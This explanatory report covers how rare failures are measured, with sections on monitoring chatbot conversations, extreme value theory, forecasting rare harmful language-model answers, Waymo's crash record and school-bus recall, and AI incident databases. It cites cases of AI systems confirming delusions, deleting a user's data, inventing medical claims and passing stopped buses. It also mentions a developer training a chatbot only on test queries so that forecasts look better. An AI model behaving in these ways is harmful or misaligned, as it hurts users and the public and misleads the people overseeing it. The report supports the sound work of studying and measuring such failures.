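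Anthropic's researchers searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for those that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026, *Who's in Charge?*). A small model first discarded clearly irrelevant conversations so that a larger model had fewer to grade. In tests, the small model kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations. The larger model rated 0.076% of all conversations as having severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion.

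That is about 1,140 conversations, but about two-thirds of them would be mistakes if the larger model wrongly gave this rating to one ordinary conversation in 2,000. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but that measure counts it as agreement when a person rates a conversation moderate and the model rates it severe.

The choice of second score determines which failures a search can find. Sheahan says OpenAI's judges look for conversations in which the user becomes more upset, then check whether the chatbot did something wrong. These conversations are about twice as likely as others to contain breaches of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, the chatbot wrote spreadsheet code that deleted all of a user's data. This twofold increase is small compared with the roughly 500-fold increase from the second score in the filter example, but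 the method can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for.

Monitoring that relies on user feedback will tend to miss failures that please the user. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of positive ratings than average. Someone who gets dangerous instructions from a chatbot is also unlikely to complain.

Vehicle developers search driving logs for unusual events. *WOD-E2E* (2025) describes how Waymo assembled a dataset of rare and difficult situations. Automated criteria selected 6,888 miles, or 0.1% of the driving searched, which implies a total of about 6.9 million miles. People then reviewed the selection and kept about 30% of it, or 0.03% of the original driving. That 30% is a much higher PPV than we could expect from a search for the filter's misses, partly because Waymo was looking for difficult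 situations rather than failures. Such situations make up at least 0.03% of the driving, and more if the automated criteria missed any.

### The cost to privacy

These methods require someone to read other people's messages. Random review is needed for an unbiased estimate, but it is more intrusive than reading only the top-scoring requests. In the filter example, reviewers read about 100,000 randomly chosen requests for each miss they find, nearly all of them from people who did nothing wrong. When they review the top-scoring requests, they read 200 per miss.

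Developers reduce the intrusion on users' privacy in several ways, each of which loses some information. OpenAI's study removed identifying details automatically and used only conversations from users who allow their data to improve its models. It also excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. Williams and colleagues say that their rates are most representative of the remaining traffic.

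Anthropic uses a system called Clio, in which a language model summarises conversations and groups similar ones, so that staff can read descriptions of groups instead of individual messages. *Clio* (2024) reports that the system has revealed coordinated misuse, such as automated spam spread across several accounts. But a group's description may leave out a failure that occurred in only one conversation, and staff who read only the description cannot check whether the model summarised that conversation correctly. Rao and colleagues list how to balance automated and human-checked monitoring among the field's open questions.

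Privacy also limits outside scrutiny. The transcripts from the Ash audit are too sensitive to publish, so nobody outside the project can check the clinicians' judgements. Williams and colleagues tested whether outsiders could use a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 to predict how often newer models would misbehave in real use. Predictions based on the newer models' answers to those chats were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from OpenAI's own recent data. This is accurate enough to show which problems are common, but the public sample of 100,000 chats per model is too small to find very rare ones.

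## Estimating severe failures from milder events

When severe failures are too rare to count, an operator may be able to estimate their rate from milder events that have the same causes. For example, drivers have many near misses for each crash, and a chatbot comes close to giving a dangerous answer more often than it gives one.

### Heinrich's triangle

The best-known version of this idea is a fixed ratio. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, a writer on industrial safety, proposed that workplaces have 300 near misses and 29 minor injuries for every major injury. People usually draw this as a triangle. If the ratio held everywhere, a factory with 600 near misses could expect two major injuries, and halving the near misses would halve the major injuries. Heinrich's original data are no longer available, so nobody can check how he arrived at the figures.

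Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, tested the triangle on data from 27,446 US mines between 2000 and 2012. The mines reported 22,140 near misses, about 147,000 lesser injuries and 1,613 permanently disabling injuries. In 668 cases, a mine had at least one death in a given year. If disabling injuries and fatal years both count as major events, there were about 10 near misses and 65 lesser injuries for each major event, compared with 300 and 29 in Heinrich's triangle. One reason for the difference is that the ratio depends on which events are counted, and mines have to report only certain kinds of near miss, such as roof falls and fires that burn for more than 30 minutes.

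Milder events helped to predict deaths. Each disabling injury multiplied the odds of a death at the same mine in the following year by 6.6, and each near miss multiplied them by 1.08. But large mines have more events of every kind. When Yorio and Moore adjusted for hours worked and the other types of event, the multipliers fell to 1.37 and 1.02, and lesser injuries no longer clearly predicted deaths. They conclude that reducing milder events should reduce deaths by "an unknown proportion". That goes further than their data, because a badly run mine may have more near misses and more deaths without the near misses causing the deaths.

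Other studies found no such link. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) found no discernible association between the rate of recordable injuries and deaths in 17 years of data. *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Barnett and Wang, Flight Safety Foundation, 2000) compared major US airlines from 1990 to early 1996 and found that those with more nonfatal events had a slightly lower risk of passenger deaths. The correlation was −0.10 for minor incidents and −0.34 for serious accidents. Fatal crashes were so rare that these negative correlations could be due to chance, but they don't support using nonfatal events to estimate the risk of death.

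It is still true, more narrowly, that a near miss is informative about deaths it could itself have caused. About three-quarters of the near misses in the mines were falls of rock from the roof or working face, which could easily have killed someone. A count of rockfalls is therefore evidence about deaths from rockfalls in a way that a count of sprained ankles is not.

### Extreme value theory

Heinrich's ratio treats all near misses alike. *Extreme value theory* also uses how close each one came to disaster. The usual procedure has four steps:

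1. Choose a measure of severity. For traffic, this is often *time to collision*, the time until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed course or speed. A time of zero is a crash.
2. Choose a threshold, such as one second, and keep only the events beyond it.
3. Fit a curve to how far those events go beyond the threshold.
4. Extend the curve to the severity that counts as failure.

The curve is the *generalized Pareto distribution*. If y is the distance beyond the threshold, the share of the retained events that go further than y is

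share = (1 + ξy ÷ σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale, and the tail parameter ξ determines how quickly extreme events become rare. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). If ξ is negative, events cannot exceed the threshold by more than −σ/ξ. If ξ is positive, there is no limit and extreme events are more common.

Suppose a junction has 1,000 events a year in which the time to collision falls below one second. In a crash the time to collision reaches zero, which is one second beyond the threshold, so y = 1. With σ = 0.2, the estimates are as follows.

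| ξ | Events below half a second | Estimated crashes a year |
|---|---|---|
| −0.20 | 31 | 0 |
| −0.15 | 44 | 0.1 |
| −0.10 | 56 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 82 | 6.7 |
| 0.10 | 107 | 17 |

Changing ξ from −0.15 to −0.10 adds only 12 events below half a second but makes the estimated number of crashes ten times higher. An analyst can typically estimate ξ to within about 0.03 from 1,000 events and to within about 0.09 from 100. A small sample can therefore be consistent with both no crashes and several a year.

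The threshold has to exclude ordinary driving, which the formula does not describe, while leaving enough events to fit. Analysts usually look for a range of thresholds over which the fitted parameters barely change.

### Checks against real crashes

Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, compared such estimates with police records for five junctions in Leeds. They simulated five hours of traffic at each junction, using a model trained on more than 1,000 hours of driving in 19 countries. They then fitted the curve to the simulated near misses to predict the number of crashes a year.

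Fitting each simulated hour separately and averaging the results put all five predictions within the 95% confidence intervals for the true crash rates, with an average error of 0.61 crashes a year. Pooling the five hours before fitting lowered the average error to 0.56, but only three predictions fell within the intervals.

These results are weaker than they look because the junctions had only 17 crashes between them in three years, which makes the intervals wide. For one junction with three crashes, any prediction from 0.21 to 2.92 a year would have counted as correct. Guessing the average true rate of 1.13 crashes a year for every junction would also have given an average error of 0.61. But that guess requires crash records, which the method does not use, and both versions of the method correctly identified the most dangerous junction. At a junction with one crash a year, however, the version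 with separate fits predicted 1.79 and the version with pooled data predicted 0.01.

The simulation also produced crashes of its own, but these were useless for predicting the real crash rate. At one junction it had 27 crashes in five hours, equivalent to 47,304 a year, when the true figure was 2.67. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which contained many near misses but few or no crashes. A simulator that is realistic enough for mild events can therefore still be badly wrong about severe ones.

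Evidence from real roads is also mixed. *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory* reports that estimates from 250,000 km of driving were "reasonable" compared with statistics for rear-end crashes. *A cross-comparison of different extreme value modeling techniques* (Niu, Sayed and colleagues, 2024) used data from four junctions in Surrey, British Columbia, and found that the accuracy of the estimates depended on the version of the method, the type of threshold and the measure of severity. *Trajectory-based real-time pedestrian crash prediction at intersections* (2025) includes a chosen constant in its formula and advises recalibrating that constant for other places. If recalibration requires local crash records, the method loses much of its advantage.

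### Forecasting rare answers from language models

A language model's answers vary, so a request that fails to produce a dangerous answer once may succeed on another attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore measure severity by a query's *elicitation probability*, p, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. In most of their experiments on dangerous information, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer directly from the model, without waiting for the model to produce it.

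They measure p for each query in a small test set and convert it to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

They then fit a straight line relating each of the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. To forecast the worst of n queries, they extend the line to a share of 1/n and convert the resulting score back to a probability.

For example, suppose the line shows that 1 query in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁸, and 1 in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁴. On this scale, a straight line means the exponent halves with every tenfold increase in queries. The worst of 10,000 queries should then have a p of about 10⁻², and the worst of 100,000 a p of about 10⁻¹. A developer who sampled one answer to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly see no harmful answers, although the worst of 100,000 queries would produce one about 10% of the time.

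The straight line is equivalent to a generalized Pareto curve for ψ with ξ fixed at 0. Fixing ξ avoids the difficulty of estimating it from ten values, but the forecast will be wrong if the true tail has another shape.

The main tests were about instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 queries about each substance. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of these queries to forecast the results for much larger sets, and compared their method with a bell curve fitted to all the scores. They also used system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, to forecast choices, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions. The table converts the average errors into factors, so 10 means ten times too high or too low.

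| Quantity forecast | Average error, straight line | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p for a harmful answer | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries with p above a set level | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | 20 | 320 |
| Highest p for a misaligned choice | 1.1 | 1.3 |

Forecasts of the highest probability of a harmful answer were within a factor of 10 in 72% of cases, but the average error was 50, so some of the others were very far off. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of 10. The straight line underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous mistake, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

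In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. In 75% of cases, they were right about whether any query would succeed more than half the time.

The forecasts never covered more than about 1,000 times as many queries as the test set. For a test set of 1,000 queries, that is about a million queries, or one day of the hypothetical filter's traffic. The test queries and the later ones also came from the same source, whereas real attackers change their wording when an attempt fails. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic and studied its models, so an independent test on real traffic would be valuable.

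Later work has tested or extended the idea without removing these limits. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses 30% of 7,725 queries to predict the risk in the other 70%. It reports success, but the second group is only about 2.3 times as large as the first. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes models so that a method based on extreme value theory can forecast their risk more accurately.

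*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a better way to score such estimates. The score can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates, and the penalty stays finite when a method estimates a probability of exactly zero, whereas the logarithmic error that Jones and colleagues use would be infinite.

### When mild events mislead

Milder events may give no sign of a severe failure that has a different cause. For example, time to collision measures the gap between vehicles, so on an empty road it would have given no warning before the Waymo car drove into floodwater. A developer could add a measure for standing water, but would first have to think of that hazard.

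The same can happen with a language model. Suppose that one query in a million contains a phrase that always produces a dangerous answer, and that similar phrases have no effect. A test set of 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of including the phrase. If the phrase is missing, the ten highest scores all come from other causes, and a line fitted to them cannot be used to estimate the risk from the phrase, even if it fits them closely.

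The ratio of severe failures to milder events can also change when developers or managers try to reduce the events they measure. Suppose a fleet of driverless cars has 8,000 near misses and 10 crashes a year. Misjudged gaps cause all the near misses and eight of the crashes. The other two crashes happen when the software fails to see an obstacle, and nothing unusual comes before them. The developer retrains the software to keep larger gaps, which cuts both the near misses and the crashes from misjudged gaps by 90%. Applying the old ratio to the remaining 800 near misses gives an estimate of one crash a year, but the true figure is 2.8, because the retraining didn't reduce the crashes from unseen obstacles.

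In this example the cars became safer, though by less than the near misses suggest. A measure can also improve when safety does not. BCSP's *Does OSHA’s Injury Tracking Application Data Provide Reliable Representation* warns that pressure to lower injury rates may lead safety staff to misreport injuries or reclassify them as non-recordable. Similarly, a developer could train a chatbot to refuse the queries in its test set, which would lower the forecast risk even if the chatbot still answered slightly different queries.

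Developers can guard against this by keeping some test queries or near-miss measures out of training, and by estimating the risk from each known cause separately. After a major update, they also need to check whether the old relation between mild and severe events still holds, which requires data on some severe events.

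## The safety record of driverless taxis

Waymo's taxis have the longest public record of any driverless service. Federal rules require companies to report crashes, and Waymo also publishes its mileage, so outsiders can compare its crash rate with that of human drivers.

### How to calculate a comparable crash rate

The comparison is a ratio of two failure rates:

relative crash rate = (Waymo crashes ÷ Waymo miles) ÷ (human crashes ÷ human miles)

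The Waymo crash data come from reports filed under the Standing General Order, which NHTSA issued in 2021. Companies must report a crash if the automation was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it. When a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica, for example, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later (NHTSA, 2026).

Until June 2025, companies had to report almost any physical contact. Human drivers usually have to report a crash to the police only if it injures someone or causes more than about $1,000 of damage, and about half of all crashes go unreported. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that some drivers leave crashes unreported to avoid higher insurance premiums. Comparing the two sets of reports directly would therefore make the software look much worse than it is.

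Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), tried to correct for this. They worked through every report on highly automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024:

1. They merged duplicates, which reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents.
2. They removed incidents that were not on a public road, were not really crashes or happened while a person was driving, along with two that had no description. This left 736.
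3. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors and the company name on the car. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, which together make up 22% of the 736.
4. They selected the 64 of these crashes that involved a Waymo car with no human driver, and divided by Waymo's driverless mileage of about 50 million.
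5. They calculated the human rate from police-reported crashes in the same urban areas and years. They left out freeways, because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them at the time.

Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

The third step has a large effect on the result. The table uses the study's counts for driverless Waymo cars.

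| Crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reported crashes on public roads | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |
| Judged "yes" or "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Judged "yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

These judgements are subjective, and many of the descriptions were vague or partly redacted. But Waymo's rate would equal the human one only if the researchers were wrong about roughly 140 of the 308 crashes they excluded.

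Teoh and colleagues also checked their judgements against signs in the reports that police were involved. Police were involved in 68% of the crashes judged "yes", 42% of those judged "maybe" and 16% of the rest. Because the last group is so large, these percentages add up to about 180 crashes with police involvement. That is more than the 159 they counted, so the figures do not support their inference that the count is conservative. If the same percentages applied to driverless Waymo cars, police would have been involved in about 83 of their crashes, or 1.7 per million miles, which is still 59% below the human rate.

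### Results by city

| City | Waymo miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |

The Austin result is almost uninformative because there were so few crashes. Waymo had two, and human drivers would have had about 1.9 over the same distance. A count that small is consistent with a true crash rate anywhere from 87% below the human rate to almost four times that rate. Even in San Francisco, where Waymo had 25 crashes, the interval runs from 4% to 58% below the human rate.

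Waymo drove mostly in Phoenix, while the human miles were spread differently across the cities, but this made little difference to the overall comparison. If people had driven Waymo's miles in each city and crashed at that city's human rate, they would have had about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, about 67% fewer.

The human benchmark also covers whole urban areas. For San Francisco, it includes Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo's service stayed roughly within the city. The two groups probably drove on different kinds of roads too. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. The researchers could not correct for this because nobody publishes mileage by speed limit for either group.

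Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than the human rate. Part of the difference arises because the Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one person who could be hurt. A known or possible injury occurred in 6 of the 31 crashes with empty cars, compared with 15 of the 33 with occupied cars. Avoiding injuries because a car is empty benefits the public, but it does not show that the software drives better.

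Teoh and colleagues also warn that a rate below the human average doesn't make a car "safe". The average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a careful, sober driver would be a harder standard to meet.

### Involvement and fault

All these rates count crashes involving a Waymo car, whoever caused them. Teoh and colleagues separately judged whether the Waymo car was the main contributor. For the 64 driverless crashes, they answered "yes" in five cases, "maybe" in five and "no" in 54. In 28 cases, the car was stationary just before the impact.

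Rear-end crashes show the difference most clearly. In those involving two vehicles, Waymo cars hit the vehicle in front at a rate 91% below that of human drivers. The software has much less control over whether another vehicle hits the car from behind, and the rate of those crashes is only 40% lower, with an interval from 65% lower to 3% higher.

The human figure of 4.06 includes drivers who were not at fault, so comparing it with only the ten "yes" and "maybe" cases divided by Waymo's mileage would give a misleading reduction of 95%. A fair comparison would require judging fault in the same way for hundreds of thousands of human crashes.

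Counting all the crashes a driverless taxi is involved in is also more cautious than counting only those where it was at fault. A taxi that brakes for no good reason may cause the driver behind to hit it, but that driver will often get the blame. In the Santa Monica crash, the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. Counting by involvement includes this crash without anyone having to decide whether a careful driver would have slowed down near a school at drop-off time.

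### Waymo's figures to June 2026

In September 2026, Waymo published results for 271 million driverless miles in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, up to the end of June. Waymo says its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. Its safety page also gives reductions for two kinds of more serious crash.

Dividing each published difference by its percentage gives the estimated number of crashes expected with human drivers, and subtracting the difference from that number gives Waymo's. For injury crashes, 841 ÷ 0.82 gives about 1,026 expected with human drivers, which leaves about 185 for Waymo. The table's intervals use these estimated counts. They allow for chance in Waymo's crashes but treat the human benchmark as exact.

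| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,026 | 185 | 82% | 79% to 84% |
| Airbag deployed | 435 | 78 | 82% | 78% to 86% |
| Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Waymo's benchmark works out at about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles of human driving, compared with 1.49 in the IIHS study. An earlier company paper, *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, used 2.80. The company's figures are higher partly because its researchers add an estimate of unreported crashes.

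Waymo's injury rate is also higher by its own count, at 0.68 per million miles compared with 0.28 in the IIHS study. Both sources give a reduction of about 80% because each treats both kinds of driver in a similar way. Mixing figures from the two sources would change the result. The IIHS count of Waymo crashes and Waymo's benchmark would give a reduction of 93%, while Waymo's count and the IIHS benchmark would give 54%.

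The larger record also includes enough crashes to settle some questions that the smaller one could not. In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% above the human rate, but that was based on only three crashes. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* reports later figures from Waymo, in which its cars had 86% fewer crashes with cyclists, 93% fewer with pedestrians and 82% fewer with motorcyclists. Waymo calculated these figures itself, and nobody outside the company seems to have repeated the IIHS study for the period since 2024.

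### Deaths

At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths over Waymo's 271 million miles. The IIHS data match the places and types of road more closely, but they count vehicles in fatal crashes instead of deaths. They show 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, about six vehicles would be in fatal crashes over Waymo's mileage. This number is higher partly because a fatal crash between two cars counts twice.

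Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes of highly automated vehicles in the federal reports up to December 2024. This is weak evidence that Waymo's vehicles are safer than human drivers. Over the 50 million miles Waymo drove, human drivers would have had about 1.1 fatal crashes on average, so an equally dangerous fleet would have had a 33% chance of having none.

The longer record includes at most three fatal crashes, because any fatal crash would be among its three crashes with serious injury or worse. The table shows what one could conclude from each possible number of fatal crashes.

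| Fatal crashes in 271 million miles | 95% upper bound per 100 million miles | Compared with the human rate of 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 50% lower |
| 1 | 1.7 | 21% lower |
| 2 | 2.3 | 5% higher |
| 3 | 2.9 | 30% higher |

If the count is zero or one fatal crash, the record is enough to conclude with 95% confidence that Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers. If it is two or three, the record is not enough, although the observed rate would still be at most half the human rate. A single crash in which a speeding driver hits a stationary Waymo car could therefore change the conclusion. The confidence bound also applies to an average over many versions of the software, and the current version has driven only a small part of the miles counted.

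### Companies that do not publish their mileage

No national rule requires companies to report how far their driverless cars travel. Waymo does so voluntarily, and other companies publish little or nothing. The IIHS study counted 41 comparable crashes, most of them in San Francisco, for driverless cars run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors that stopped driverless operation in October 2023. Cruise's crash rate cannot be calculated without its cars' mileage. It would equal the human rate in San Francisco if the cars had driven about 17 million miles, but would be more than three times as high if they had driven 5 million.

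Even Waymo publishes only its driverless mileage. Its cars had another 25 comparable crashes with a human supervisor in the driver's seat, but outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for supervised driving without knowing the mileage.

Waymo (2025) describes downloadable files that list the company's miles by location and its crashes with their federal report numbers. Anyone can check the crashes against the regulator's records, but no similar public record exists for the miles. Only a very large error in the mileage would reverse the IIHS result, because Waymo's rate would equal the human rate only if its cars had driven 16 million miles instead of 50 million. A small error could still matter in San Francisco, where the interval nearly includes no difference.

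Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage every month for each location, with separate figures for driverless and supervised driving. They consider their method unsustainable because three people cannot keep reading every description as fleets grow. The regulator's 2025 change to the reporting threshold will reduce the work, but it also means that a fall in reports after June 2025 is not evidence of safer cars.

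### Cars that passed stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo's taxis began to break this rule after a software update in August 2025, according to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed that December.

The software already had a feature that kept cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The August version changed how it predicted other road users' behavior. Combined with the existing feature, this change sometimes caused a car that had stopped for a school bus to calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on. Waymo released this version across most of its fleet in mid-September.

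Three groups noticed the problem separately. Waymo's monitoring staff detected an event on September 22 in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued. In October, engineers investigated an increase in such events and found the cause.

NHTSA learned of the problem from a media report about a Waymo car in Atlanta, also on September 22. The car drove around the front of a school bus while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 based on that one event. Its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) explains that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so there had very likely been other such events.

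The school district in Austin recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars during the school year. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to The Robot Report. The district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times. NHTSA asked Waymo by email whether it had agreed to this and whether it had a fix (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

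On October 30, Waymo decided to release a correction outside its normal schedule, and it installed the correction gradually between November 5 and November 17. On December 2, its safety board decided to recall 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of no collisions linked to the fault, but it knew of 12 police citations, all dated between September 25 and November 14.

The first reports that the fix had failed were ambiguous. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the Austin school district told the regulator about five incidents in November that came after Waymo said it had updated the software. The update took 12 days to reach every car, so some of the five may have involved cars still running the old version.

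The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, describes a later incident, on January 12, 2026, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who can advise the car from a distance, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

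This failure differed from the one in the recall because the software had stopped correctly and sent the right query. The fix could therefore have removed the original fault completely without preventing this incident. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary account in March.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query", an investigation into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025, the date by which Waymo said every car had the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA has not concluded that the fix failed. It also has not published the total number of incidents, according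 to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

### Why the crash rate did not reveal the failure

None of the known violations caused a collision, so monitoring Waymo's crash count alone would not have revealed the fault.

A collision would hardly have shown up in the crash count either. Between mid-September and November 17, Waymo's cars drove roughly 18 million miles. At the rate in the IIHS study, they would have had about 23 police-reportable crashes. If a car had struck a child while passing a bus, the count would have risen to 24, but chance alone typically moves such a count by about five.

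A low average can hide a serious fault around stopped school buses, because taxis rarely encounter them. Waymo's engineers found the fault because they were counting this kind of event. The regulator and the school district each started from individual incidents.

Later in 2026, Waymo responded more cautiously when its cars had trouble with construction zones. It restricted freeway driving until it could find and address the causes, according to NHTSA (2026). In the earlier school-bus case, a Waymo car was still driving along an Austin bus route at 7:55 on a January morning, two months after the school district had asked the company to stay away at such times.

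### What would show that the fix worked

The fix may have reduced incidents even though most of them came after it. The faulty version was in wide use for about nine weeks of term before November 17, 2025, and roughly 36 weeks of term followed before the regulator opened its query. If the fix had cut weekly incidents by 70%, the later period would still have had more of them, because 36 weeks at 30% of the earlier rate would produce as many incidents as 10.8 weeks at the full rate. The fleet was also driving more miles each week.

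Waymo's statement about citations is weak evidence in the other direction, because a car receives a citation only if someone records the violation, reports it and persuades the police to act. The Austin and Atlanta school districts reported violations to the police, while Los Angeles had no documented incidents, according to Education Week (2026). The difference could reflect the cars' behaviour or how closely each district monitored them. Schools were also closed for part of the period since March.

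The most important missing figure is the number of times Waymo's cars have encountered a stopped school bus. NHTSA asked Waymo for this number, vehicle by vehicle, in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It also asked which software version was running in each incident, what role remote assistants played and how Waymo first learned of the event. With those answers, an analyst could calculate the failure rate per encounter for each software version.

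Suppose, with invented figures, that cars with the faulty version passed 20 of every 10,000 stopped buses they met, 15 because of the software's own decision and 5 because of a remote assistant's mistake. A perfect software fix would lower the total from 20 to 5. Someone who saw only the total might think the fix had partly failed, even though the remaining violations all came from remote assistants' mistakes.

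Waymo would need about 20,000 encounters without a software-caused failure to show, at 95% confidence, that the rate of such failures had fallen by at least 90%, from 15 to 1.5 per 10,000 encounters. If one such failure occurred, it would need about 32,000 encounters in total. Only encounters handled by the corrected software would count. The August update introduced the fault, and a later update that changed how the car predicts other road users' behavior could bring it back.

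The count also has to include violations that nobody reported. Waymo could search its cars' recordings for every stopped school bus, and the school districts could check the results against their own cameras. The bus in the January incident had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms. If someone also counted the vehicles that stopped, the same footage would show how often human drivers fail to stop. Comparing that rate with the rate for Waymo's cars would test the company's statement to Axios that its corrected software handles school buses better than people do.

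## What incident databases record and what can be inferred

In the school-bus case, the regulator and the Austin school district both started from individual incidents. Incident databases collect and publish such incidents from many companies. The AI Incident Database (AIID), one of the largest, is meant to help researchers and developers avoid repeating bad outcomes.

The founders of the AI Incident Database (AIID) took the idea for it from aviation. Specialist teams investigate air accidents and publish detailed findings, but the AIID has no investigators and relies mainly on news reports. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, accept the criticism that these reports usually lack the technical detail a developer would need to avoid the same mistake.

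### One event in the AI Incident Database

In August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported on a patient who had agreed to let AI transcribe her first appointment with a urologist. The software, a medical scribe, added a false claim that she used psychedelic mushrooms. By September 21 the database's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, listed the event as Incident 1695.

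Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, set out the steps for such an event:

1. *Report.* Someone submits the article's address, title, author, dates and full text. The article is a "report", which the database treats as evidence. The incident record is a separate summary that editors write.
2. *Screening.* An editor asks whether there was a specific event, whether an AI system was involved, whether it helped to cause the outcome, whether there was harm or a credible near harm, and whether the evidence is adequate.
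3. *Grouping.* The editor searches for an existing record of the same event. A second article, a lawsuit or a recall normally joins that record. A new event that involves the same system, similar causes and similar harm may become a *variant* of the old one.
4. *Classification.* The editor tags the developer, the organisation that used the system, the people harmed and the technology. General tags such as "chatbots" help users find similar events.
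5. *Publication.* The editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, checks them against the source and publishes the record.

The title of Incident 1695 includes the word "reportedly". The database records public allegations of harm, and its editors do not decide whether each one is true.

Grouping articles by incident prevents double counting. One record covers an accident at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey, where a robot punctured a can of bear repellent. One headline mentioned 54 workers treated and another mentioned 24 sent to hospital, so someone counting articles could have recorded two accidents.

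The screening rules exclude many failures that an operator would want to know about. Editors count it as a near harm if a robot behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down. A chatbot's wrong answer normally qualifies only if it leads to harm. Most of the 3,650 dangerous requests that the hypothetical filter lets through in a year would therefore not qualify, even if the operator published every one.

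Editors also have to decide how many incidents to count in a series of events. They could record the 19 school-bus violations in Austin as one incident with a common cause, or as several if separate records would be useful. Waymo's later recall would not count as another incident, because the guide treats a recall as a response to earlier events.

### The OECD monitor and AIAAIC

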